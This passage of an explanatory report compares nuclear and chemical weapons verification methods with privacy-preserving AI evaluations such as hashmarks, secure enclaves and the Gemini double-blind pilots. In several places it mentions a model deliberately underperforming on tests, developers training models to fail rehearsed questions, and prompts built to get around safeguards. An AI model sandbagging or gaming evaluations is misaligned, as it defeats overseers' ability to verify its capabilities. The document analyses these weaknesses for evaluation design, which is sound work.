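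Later versions measured real plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom wanted the instrument to recognize weapons-grade material, but a host may regard the exact mix of isotopes in its warheads as secret. The instrument therefore reports only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. It does not measure the plutonium's mass, so a green light cannot show that there is enough for a weapon.

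The designers kept the instrument cheap, portable and battery-powered, and built it in separate modules from standard commercial components. They also wrote two versions of the software that did the same calculations, to find out which would be easier to authenticate. One was in Ada, a programming language that is fairly easy to read but has to be translated for the machine by another program. The other was in assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to what the processor executes.

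In autumn 2012, the designers tested the instrument on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They then modified the analysis to make it more accurate and tested the instrument again in 2014 on internationally recognized reference samples. By 2015 the instrument could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The designers also used the results to help estimate how often it would wrongly pass or fail a sample.

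The laboratory tests used samples with a range of isotope ratios, so they showed how the instrument behaved on both sides of the threshold. An inspector would have only one result, from an object of unknown composition, and Norway and the United Kingdom say the remaining challenge is interpreting such a result. They call the instrument a research tool and say it would be difficult to use in a real inspection. Joint design also requires the two sides to cooperate for years before the first inspection, which was easier for these two allies than it would be for rivals.

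### Old processors and random selection

Even a jointly designed device needs components that both sides can trust. A modern processor has billions of transistors, the switches that carry out its calculations, and nobody can check them all for a hidden function. IBX II uses the 6502, a processor designed in the 1970s with 4,237 transistors. Kütt told Princeton Engineering that scientists can check every one.

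Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for trusting such an old chip. It can do so little that a hidden program would be very hard to fit in, and the people who made it decades ago had no reason to sabotage an inspection system that nobody had yet imagined. Hobbyists and researchers have also photographed its circuits, mapped them completely and built a working copy from individual transistors.

In the tests, IBX II produced spectra very similar to those from a modern detector system and could detect subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes. The researchers used small laboratory sources of sodium and cesium, so the results show that the old processor is fast enough but not whether the system can tell a warhead from a good decoy. Besides the 6502, inspectors would have to authenticate the separate chip that digitizes the pulses and the commercial module that provides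 the high voltage, although Kütt and Glaser say simpler parts could replace the module.

Random selection could address tampering after manufacture. The British and Norwegian teams used it for seals in their 2010 exercise, and the same reasoning applies to instruments. Suppose a host supplies ten units of the same design and has secretly altered one. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. They have a one-in-ten chance of using the altered unit. Otherwise, they take it apart and may discover the alteration. If the host alters two or more, the inspectors are certain to take at least one of them apart.

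The host can keep the unit that measured the warhead, since the inspectors get their evidence from the other units. But random selection only works if taking a unit apart would reveal an alteration, which is much more likely with simple hardware. Both sides also have to watch the chosen unit until the measurement. The teams in 2010 did not manage this with their seals.

In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Helguero and Hammon propose supplying the instrument's hardware and built-in software separately as another way to make it easier to trust.

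### Blinded analysis under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Inspectors have never used these barriers to verify warheads under a treaty, but chemical weapons inspectors regularly use a similar idea. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and its schedules list the chemicals inspectors should look for. At some commercial plants, inspectors take samples to check that no undeclared scheduled chemicals are present. The samples may also contain ingredients the company wants to keep secret from competitors.

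The inspectors' main instrument separates a mixture into its components and records a pattern of masses for each one. Originally, someone had to study all the data to find a chemical weapon agent, so they could also learn what else was in the mixture. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, says this risk was a critical issue for the United States and many other countries when they considered the treaty. In 1995, NIST scientist Steve Stein began developing a program called AMDIS to solve the problem.

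AMDIS compares each component with a library of chemical weapon agents and the ingredients used to make them, and reports only the matches. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a US government guide for companies, a match must score above 80%, and the final result shows only the chemical the inspectors were looking for. The instrument can detect scheduled chemicals at concentrations as low as 1 to 10 parts per million, but it does not measure how much is present.

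Inspectors run a known mixture through the instrument before the samples and again at the end of the day. They also split each sample into eight portions. If the result is unclear, at least two independent laboratories can analyze some of the remaining portions, so the evidence does not depend on a single machine.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections, and its Scientific Advisory Board concluded that this method met the treaty's needs without threatening commercial secrets. But the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2003) describes a serious limitation. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not its schedules list the chemical. In a note introducing the report, the Director-General warned that verification "is blinded" to unlisted chemicals if inspectors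 search only for listed ones. The board thought unlisted chemicals could appeal to anyone who wanted to avoid detection.

The library may not include every chemical on the schedules. Blum and Mamidanna (2014), in *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, point out that one schedule entry covers an infinite number of chemicals, whereas the OPCW's database had about 5,200 mass patterns. Specialist laboratories can identify chemicals missing from the database with several other techniques, but an inspector who sees only the matches cannot know that there is anything to send to those laboratories. The OPCW's own laboratory acknowledges that the restricted mode some companies require can prevent its chemists from fully describing a sample.

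### Confirming a warhead and searching for something forbidden

A verifier checking that a hazardous capability has been removed from an AI model is in much the same position as the chemical inspector. Both look for something that should be absent, inside something valuable that the owner wants to keep private, and the owner benefits if they find nothing.

A detector that stops working is more dangerous when inspectors are checking that something is absent than when they are checking that it is present. If a warhead detector stops registering radiation, a real warhead will fail the test, so the host has a strong reason to have the fault fixed. If a chemical instrument stops registering anything, the plant will appear clean whether or not it is. Testing the instrument on a known mixture guards against this by showing that it can still detect the relevant chemicals. An AI evaluation could include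 a comparable check by running the same tests on a model known to have the capability, such as the unfiltered models in the protein study.

A developer that removed only the tested subjects from a model could pass the test, just as a plant making an unlisted agent could pass an inspection that checks only for listed ones.

A negative result is weaker evidence of absence for an AI model than for a chemical sample. If the instrument is working and the library includes the chemical, a chemical inspector knows roughly what concentration would have escaped detection. AI evaluators have no such figure, because a capability that does not appear in one test may appear with better elicitation.

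An AI developer also cannot safely know as much about the search as the owner of a chemical plant can. The US government offers to install AMDIS and the OPCW's library on a company's own equipment before an inspection, and generally proposes that the plant analyze a sample from the same point first. Knowing the library does not make a listed chemical undetectable, but an AI developer that rehearsed with the verifier's questions could train the model to do badly on exactly those questions. An information barrier for AI models would therefore have to hide the test from the developer as well as the model from the verifier.

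## Evaluations that protect the secrets of both sides

Researchers have proposed several ways to test a model while the developer keeps the weights private and the verifier keeps the questions, or at least the answers, private. The methods differ mainly in where the test runs, which can be on the developer's computers, at an organization both sides trust, or inside a processor neither side can look into.

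### Publishing a test without its answer key

An ordinary test of hazardous knowledge, published with its correct answers, would serve as a guide to the subject. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, borrowed a solution from password security. A website does not need to store its users' passwords. It can store a hash of each one, which is a short string that a one-way function computes from the password. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the two strings. A hashmark treats the answers to test questions in the same way:

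1. Several experts write questions about their subject, hash the correct answers, and send the questions and hashes to an organizer, the auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they can and send back only hashes.
3. The auditor keeps a question if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree.
4. The auditor publishes the questions and hashes. A developer hashes its model's answers and counts the matches.

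The auditor can confirm that the experts agree without learning any answers, and the developer does not have to send its weights to anyone.

Changing one character of an answer changes its hash completely, so each question needs a short answer with only one correct form, such as the standard name of a chemical. This rules out many tasks that evaluators now rely on, such as finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice network. Comparing hashes also favors a developer that claims to have removed a capability, because a correct answer in different words gets no credit.

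The answers must be hard to guess as well. If an answer is either "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both and see which one matched. Bricman therefore recommends a slow hash function, set so that one core of an ordinary processor needs about a minute per guess. Each hash also includes the question, so an attacker cannot prepare one table of guesses for the whole test. At a minute per guess, trying 10,000 chemical names for one question would take about a week on one core, but only ten minutes on a thousand. The delay would stop a casual guesser more easily than a government or a large company.

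A language model could shorten the search by suggesting the most likely answers first. A model that usually fails on its first attempt might succeed within a hundred, and the published hash would show which attempt was right. Bricman replies that such a model arguably had some of the knowledge already. He also acknowledges that the protocol cannot ensure honesty. The developer runs the test and reports the score, and the verifier has to trust that the developer reported it truthfully and that the model did not give wrong answers on purpose.

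### When the questions are dangerous too

A hashmark's questions are public, and in some fields they reveal too much even without answers. For example, a reader can infer from a question about why one step in a procedure tends to fail that the step matters. The auditor could hide the important questions among many less relevant ones, but some would be unsafe to publish even then.

One proposed remedy is a third organization that acts as a kind of escrow agent. The verifier would send its questions to the organization's secure computing center, and the developer would send a copy of the model. The organization would run the test, report the result and delete everything it had received. Neither party would see the other's material, but the organization would see all of it. Both would have to trust that the organization was honest, that its systems were secure and that it had deleted the files.

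Moving the model could also be hard, because developers run their largest models on purpose-built systems. An inspector could instead set up the test in the developer's data center and make sure the questions and records were deleted afterward. But the questions would then be on computers that the developer knows far better than the inspector does.

In the Trilateral Initiative, Russia and the United States insisted on an information barrier between the inspectors and the secret measurements, even though the inspectors came from a third party, the IAEA. AI developers may be just as unwilling to let an outside organization hold a full copy of their weights.

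### Searching private training data

To check a claim that training data was filtered, a verifier needs to know what the data contained. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, demonstrated how an outsider could search such data without receiving it. They used OpenMined's program PySyft, which lets an outsider submit code to run on data that stays with its owner.

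EleutherAI played the developer. It first gave the evaluator mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but invented contents, so that the evaluator could write and test a query. EleutherAI then read and approved the query, ran it on the real data, and inspected the results before releasing a summary.

The data consisted of more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but some came from a private AISI collection that contained a lot of sensitive information about three biological agents. These were fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The evaluator's keyword search for the three agents flagged about 60 documents.

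| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

The search only had to determine whether the data contained each agent, so it did not have to find every document. If a search had a 60% chance of finding each relevant document, and its misses were independent, it would miss all of five documents only about 1% of the time. Real misses are not independent, however. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents, and a search that misses one document because of an unfamiliar name will probably miss others that use the same name.

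The low figures in the middle column cause the opposite problem. About nine in ten of the documents flagged for "RSV" were irrelevant, so the search might well have flagged something even if the developer had removed the subject completely.

This method protected the data but not the evaluator's test, because EleutherAI had to read the query before approving it. In a real inspection, the developer would learn which terms the verifier was looking for. The verifier would also have to trust the developer to run the query on the real training data and report the results honestly. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* leaves verifying this to future work. Bucknall and colleagues add that checking whether a dataset contains a particular item can expose a copyright violation but is probably not enough for a full search for harmful content.

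### Testing inside a protected processor

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected part of a processor that can attest which program it ran while hiding the data. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties who distrust each other can use one:

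1. The enclave starts and computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads.
2. The chip signs a report containing the hashes. This report is the attestation.
3. The developer and the verifier each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to run. If the source code is public and always produces identical files, either of them can build the software and work out the correct hashes.
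4. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the verifier sends the questions, both in encrypted form. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the owner of the computer cannot read them.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that releases one combined score and a signed statement tying that score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. A public log keeps a copy of the statement. The model's hash is a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. When a customer uses the model later, a second enclave can confirm that its weights match the ones tested, so a developer could not pass the test with one version and sell another unnoticed.

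The team tested the prototype on the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The Amazon enclaves it used could not run on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs large models.

| | Enclave | Similar server, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
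| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running the test in an enclave roughly doubled its price, and running it without a GPU multiplied the price by about 22, so the two together made the test about 48 times as expensive. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce this to about five times.

The drop in correct answers is a more serious problem for a claim that a capability has been removed. To fit the model into the enclave's memory, the team had to compress it by storing each weight less precisely, and they also reduced the amount of text the model could handle at once. A verifier testing for a hazardous capability could mistake the effect of such changes for that of removal.

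*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial of a GPU enclave across two organizations, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. The trial used public stand-ins for both secrets: an old model, GPT-2, and five rows of a biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Only 71 seconds of that was spent moving the files, running the test and returning the result. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

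### The Gemini pilots

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first such tests with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest in a family that Google had released the year before. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, which had held them in reserve and never given them to any model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

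In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the responses either. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the responses in its test. It gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a score. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, said it took no payment for the work.

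An enclave protects data only if the software inside it does not send the data out. Each side therefore wants to read the other's code, but that code may contain trade secrets too. The design lets a party black out parts of its code. A checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can communicate with the outside.

The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Gemini depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, because each build includes private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

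Google also owned the cloud computers. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not work together against the user, but AVERI was protecting its prompts from the cloud provider itself. The pilot still made it much harder for Google to record the prompts than an ordinary test over the internet would have, but AVERI had to rely on Google more than the design is meant to require.

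The enclave added less than 5% to the computing, according to measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia that Trask and colleagues cite. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. The model fit on a single GPU, but the largest models need many connected GPUs. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns that the timing of messages between them might reveal proprietary information about a model.

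Neither pilot tested a claim that a capability had been removed. AILuminate measures whether a model gives harmful responses, so a model that still had the dangerous knowledge but refused every request would score well.

### A classifier for nuclear questions

Some tests need knowledge that a government has classified. Anthropic worked on one with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. Together they built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into benign and concerning ones. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that such sensitive information makes the risks hard for "a private company acting alone" to evaluate.

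Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic and the Department of Energy had been partners for over a year when Anthropic announced a classifier for detecting dangerous nuclear conversations in August 2025. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) supplied a list of signs of nuclear risk. The partners tested the classifier on more than 300 synthetic prompts, which kept users' conversations private, and the NNSA checked whether the verdicts were correct. An expert can mark a verdict right or wrong without explaining the classified facts behind that judgment, and so acts as a human information barrier.

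Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing, which would mean about a dozen mistakes on 300 prompts. The company had already begun using it on real conversations and said early results were good. It planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. FedScoop notes that the classifier could flag innocent conversations.

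The classifier detects misuse and does not change what Claude knows, so it counts as suppression rather than removal. The two partners also wanted the same result, whereas a verifier who doubted a company's claim would need more control over the prompts and how the company ran the test.

### What repeated answers give away

Each of the NNSA's judgments disclosed a little about what the agency considers sensitive, and several hundred together disclosed more. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and k answers carry at most k bits, but a few bits can be enough to reveal a secret.

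Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the enclave reports only whether the model's score reached a chosen threshold. A verifier who could change the threshold between runs could find the exact score in at most seven runs, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities and there are only 101 possible scores. A warhead inspector who could keep changing the plutonium threshold could likewise work out the isotope mix that the barrier was meant to hide.

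The verifier's answer key can leak in a similar way. Bricman considered having a hashmark report only the total number of correct answers, so that nobody would know which were correct. But anyone who could repeat the test could change one answer at a time and learn that the original answer was right if the total fell.

Outputs can also reveal things about the model itself. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators have good reasons to want the probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs, but that these probabilities can help outsiders work out its architecture. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes attacks that use a model's outputs to infer whether particular items were in its training data. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their enclaves do not prevent a customer from extracting information about the model through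 prompts.

The two sides can limit these leaks by agreeing in advance on the questions, the threshold and the number of runs. PySyft helps because both sides have to approve a computation before it runs. But a good evaluator often decides what to ask next after reading the last response, and fixed rules prevent that.

### Two demands and one green light

An instrument for inspecting warheads must be certified to satisfy the host and authenticated to satisfy the inspector. Evaluating an AI model also requires protecting the verifier's questions.

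| Method | What protects the developer's secrets | What protects the verifier's test | Why the verifier should believe the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashmark | The developer runs the test itself | Slow hashing protects the answers, but the questions are public | Only the developer's word |
| Third organization | The organization's security and its deletion of the model | The same organization | The organization's honesty |
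| Remote query | The developer reviews every query and result | Nothing, since the developer reads the query | Only the developer's word |
| Enclave | The chip and the agreed software | The chip and the agreed software | The chip's attestation, and in the Gemini pilots also Google's services |

Only the enclave gives both sides a technical reason for trust, but it makes both depend on the chip. Scientists can check every transistor in the old processor in IBX II, but nobody can do that for the chips that run large AI models. Trask and colleagues argue that the parts of the system that outsiders cannot inspect are the same for every customer, so the operator of a computer cannot alter them to target one user. But the manufacturer of a new chip, unlike the makers of that old processor, knows that companies and governments will use it to protect valuable secrets.

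Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But every chip would hold the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any one could expose both. This would improve authentication but weaken certification, much as giving one side more time alone with a warhead detector does. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a chip, but they currently take much more computing.

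Even if both sides trust the enclave completely, its answer is only as good as the test. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model still has the capability. Let m be the probability that the test misses a capability that is there, and f the probability that a model without the capability fails anyway. If the model passes, the probability that it still has the capability is

p · m / (p · m + (1 − p) · (1 − f))

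If p is 50%, m is 30% and f is zero, there is still a 23% chance that the capability remains after a pass. An attestation assures the verifier that the agreed test ran on the agreed model, but it does not lower m. Poorly chosen questions, weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance by the model all raise m, and a pass does not reveal whether any of these problems occurred.

An enclave could attest to any AILuminate result, but the result depends heavily on the test. MLCommons warns that doing well on AILuminate does not mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weaknesses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse when the prompts were designed to get around its safeguards.

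A one-bit answer also hides evidence that the test has gone wrong. SecureBio, for example, could not have learned from a single pass or fail that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes swapped a dangerous genetic sequence for a harmless one. AVERI did not face this problem, because its staff could read all of Gemini's responses. In a test of knowledge about biological weapons, however, a capable model's full responses could give the evaluators the information that both sides want to contain.

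## Zero-knowledge comparison of warheads

Information barriers and secure enclaves both process secret data and then keep it from leaking, so both sides have to trust the hardware. In 2012, Glaser and colleagues proposed comparing a warhead with a reference item using measurements that never record the secret, so that inspectors could look at all the data. They borrowed the idea from cryptography. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, according to *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* by Philippe, Barak and Glaser.

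### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ordinary proofs usually reveal more. For example, the simplest way to prove that 8,633 is not prime is to point out that it equals 89 × 97, which also reveals the factors. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the factors exist without revealing them.

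Such a proof has three properties. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, explain what each would require of a warhead inspection:

- Completeness: every real warhead passes.
- Soundness: every fake fails.
- Zero knowledge: if the host is honest, the inspector learns only whether the item is genuine.

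In practice, the first two guarantees hold only with high probability, because measurements are noisy and the procedure relies on chance. Philippe and colleagues add that soundness holds only if the inspector follows the procedure, and that zero knowledge holds only if the host does, so a host that cheats may expose its own secrets.

By this definition, an information barrier with one green and one red light is also a zero-knowledge proof, provided both sides can trust it.

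### Ten pairs of buckets

Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them.
3. If the buckets in every pair match, Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
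4. Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets and accepts the proof if the totals are equal.

Suppose Alice is lying, and the bags hold 30 and 35 marbles. To make the totals match, she has to put five extra marbles in one bucket beforehand. Her odds are the same as those of a host who tampers with one of ten instruments: a one-in-ten chance if she alters one pair, and none if she alters more. With fresh buckets each time, her chance of getting through k rounds is

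(1/10)^k

so three rounds reduce it to one in a thousand.

Bob learns very little about the bags from his last count. If both buckets hold 6,214 marbles, Alice might have started with 6,184 and added 30, or with 6,134 and added 80. He would learn more from a total of 12, since neither bag could then have held more than 12. Alice can make revealing totals as rare as she likes by choosing her starting numbers from a wider range.

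### Counting modulo 8

The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles. A source fires them at the object, and an array of detectors on the far side counts those that pass through. Together, the counts form an image similar to an X-ray, which would reveal the design. In the 2012 proposal, the host therefore sets each detector in one array to a secret random number before the measurement, and gives the matching detector in a second array the same number. One array measures the reference warhead and the other measures the test item.

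The detectors also keep only part of the count. Glaser and colleagues use the example of 137,531 neutrons. In binary notation, the last digits of that number vary by chance, while the first digits could give away design information. The detector keeps three digits in between, which are 100 here, or 4 in ordinary notation. If the host had set the detector to 5, the sum would be 9. Three binary digits can only represent the numbers from 0 to 7, so the detector starts again from zero after 7, like a car's odometer, and ends up showing 1:

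(5 + 4) mod 8 = 1

"Mod 8" means the remainder after dividing by 8. An inspector who sees a 1 cannot work back to the 4, because the host was equally likely to have started with any number from 0 to 7. This fixes the small information leak in the marble example, since no result reveals more than another.

The comparison still works. If the test item matches the reference, its detector also goes from 5 to 1, apart from small random differences. If the test item gives a 6 instead of a 4, its detector shows 3, because 5 + 6 = 11, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 8. The inspector learns that the numbers the two items gave differ by 2, but not what those numbers were.

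The researchers simulated this on a computer with a simplified plutonium component. When they removed 800 grams of plutonium, the two arrays differed clearly. They could also detect when the plutonium had been replaced with lead, or with plutonium dioxide containing the same mass of plutonium. They called the detector hypothetical and did not estimate an error rate.

### Preloaded bubble detectors

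In 2013, Glaser, Barak and Goldston replaced the modular sums with a method that needs no electronics in the detectors, to guard against tampering and snooping (*Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*). The version published in *Nature* in 2014 works the same way.

A bubble detector is a tube of gel containing thousands of tiny liquid droplets. An energetic neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. Bubbles from several exposures add up, so the host can "preload" a detector by exposing it to neutrons before the inspection.

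The host no longer picks the starting number at random. Let N_max be the number of bubbles that would form with nothing in front of the detector, and N_exp the number the host expects with the reference warhead in the way. The host chooses the preload N_pre so that

N_pre + N_exp = N_max

If N_max is 1,000 and the host expects 300 bubbles at one position, it preloads 700 there. At a position where it expects 550, it preloads 450. Both detectors should finish at about 1,000, a number the inspector knew from the start. The inspection has seven steps:

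1. The two sides choose a reference warhead, ideally at random from a deployment site, and put it and the test items in sealed containers.
2. They agree on N_max.
3. The inspector announces how to turn the containers and where to put the detectors.
4. The host preloads the detectors in pairs, in private, and covers them so that nobody can see the bubbles.
5. For each pair, the inspector chooses which detector to use on the reference and which to use on the test item.
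6. Both items receive the same number of neutrons.
7. The two sides count the bubbles. If the items match, every total should be close to N_max.

Even the random variation in the totals, normally about the square root of the average count, could reveal information about the warhead. If the average total were 1,000 bubbles and the host put exactly 700 in the detector every time, only the other 300 would vary, by about 17. An inspector who saw this instead of the expected variation of about 32, the square root of 1,000, could work out that the warhead had let through 300. The preload therefore needs natural variation too, which it has if the host makes it with a neutron source.

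Glaser and colleagues simulated an inspection of a ball that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. The ball is 19 centimeters across and made of rings of tungsten and other non-nuclear materials. In the simulation, they replaced the tungsten with lead and set the test to wrongly reject 5% of matching items. With 60 to 65 detectors, the most effective statistical method missed fewer than 1% of the altered items. The simulations for the *Nature* paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, included a smaller change, the removal of 543 grams of tungsten (7% of the total), according to slides from a 2015 talk with the same title. The paper's abstract reports "a high degree of discrimination" for its simulated diversions.

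### The odds for a host that cheats

A host that submits a fake as the test item can preload one set of detectors to suit the fake and the other to suit the reference. If the inspector happens to pair each set with the item it suits, all the totals come out right. Otherwise the totals for both items are wrong. The host has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in each round, and a 1-in-32 chance (about 3%) of escaping it in five rounds.

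Testing many items together is faster. Philippe and colleagues give an example with 25 items, one reference and 26 preloaded sets. A host that includes a single fake avoids detection only if the inspector assigns the fake's own preload to it, so the host has a 96% chance of being caught in one round.

A host might do better with more fakes. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, consider n items, including the reference, of which s are fakes with preloads to suit them. The host escapes if the inspector's random choices match all the preloads to the right kind of item, which has a probability of

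1 / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. For ten items, the probability is 1 in 10 with one fake, 1 in 252 with five, and 1 in 10 again with nine. Substituting every warhead except the reference is therefore no riskier than substituting one, and the host has much more to gain from it.

The measurement may also miss a mismatch. If β is the probability of that, the host's chance of escaping with nine fakes is at most about

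1/n + (1 − 1/n) · β

With ten items and a β of 10%, this comes to 19%. Philippe and colleagues think that might be enough to deter cheating. A second independent round would reduce the figure to less than 4%.

A host caught cheating may also reveal secrets, because a preload that does not match the item leaves part of the hidden image visible. John Finney of University College London called this a "nice twist" in Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*.

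### Steel and aluminum cubes at Princeton

The Princeton team built a small version of the system with a neutron generator and seven bubble detectors in a row. A pattern of two-inch steel and aluminum cubes stood in for the warhead. In *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues describe a first test in 2015 with an N_max of only 154 bubbles, which took about six minutes of exposure.

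For the 2016 experiment, the team summed ten exposures of about four minutes each, which raised N_max to 1,191. The table shows results for one matching object and four altered ones. The P value is the probability that a matching object would produce differences at least as large as those observed.

| Change from the reference | P value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.474 |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
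| One steel cube added | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 0.013 |

The matching object's totals varied around N_max about as much as expected by chance, so an inspector would have learned nothing about the pattern. The first three alterations were obvious. The last would fail a test that rejects P values below 5% but pass one that rejects only those below 1%. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes of this size.

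The tests used simple objects in one orientation, with one neutron energy and no nuclear material. They included only one matching object, so they could not show how often the system would reject a genuine item.

Vavrek and colleagues raise the more basic objection that fast neutrons pass through different isotopes of an element in much the same way, so a host might pass inspection after replacing weapons-grade plutonium with a less valuable mixture of plutonium isotopes. They also think well-chosen substitutes made of other elements could sometimes work. The Princeton team has proposed adding measurements at lower neutron energies, which distinguish the isotopes better, and has simulated them on plutonium spheres.

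### Gamma rays and slow neutrons at MIT

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started from the problem of substituted materials and published a design in 2016, in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. The group tested the design on a simulated version of the Soviet warhead that scientists had measured aboard the *Slava*. The simulation used pairs of 21-second measurements, according to MIT News.

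In this method, gamma rays pass through the warhead. Each isotope absorbs gamma rays at its own energies, so the beam comes out weaker at those energies. The beam then hits a foil containing the same isotopes, in amounts only the host knows. The foil absorbs some of the remaining gamma rays and re-emits them, and detectors shielded from the warhead record what comes off the foil. The reading depends on both the warhead and the foil, so the inspector cannot easily separate their effects. But two identical warheads measured with the same foil should give the same reading.

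Vavrek and colleagues tested this with uranium plates between layers of plastic. For the fakes, they replaced the uranium with lead of almost exactly the same mass per unit of area, which an ordinary X-ray would probably not have detected. They measured each object for about an hour and calculated

ν = (T_cand − T_temp) / √(δ_cand² + δ_temp²)

Here T_cand and T_temp are the strengths of the uranium signals from the candidate object and the reference, and each δ is the uncertainty in the corresponding signal. If the objects match, ν should usually be between −2 and 2.

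The matching object had a ν of 1.7, mainly because the beam had changed slightly between days. The three comparisons with all-lead fakes gave 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7, and a fake with half its uranium replaced by lead gave 4.6. An alarm set at 3 would have caught every fake, and by chance alone it would go off for about one matching object in 370. The researchers suggest a limit of 5 if the priority is to avoid false alarms, but that limit would have missed the half-lead fake.

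Real warheads are thicker than these plates, and the signals from weapons materials are weaker. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could detect a lead substitute in 15 to 20 minutes per view for one published warhead model, but would need about five hours for the hardest model.

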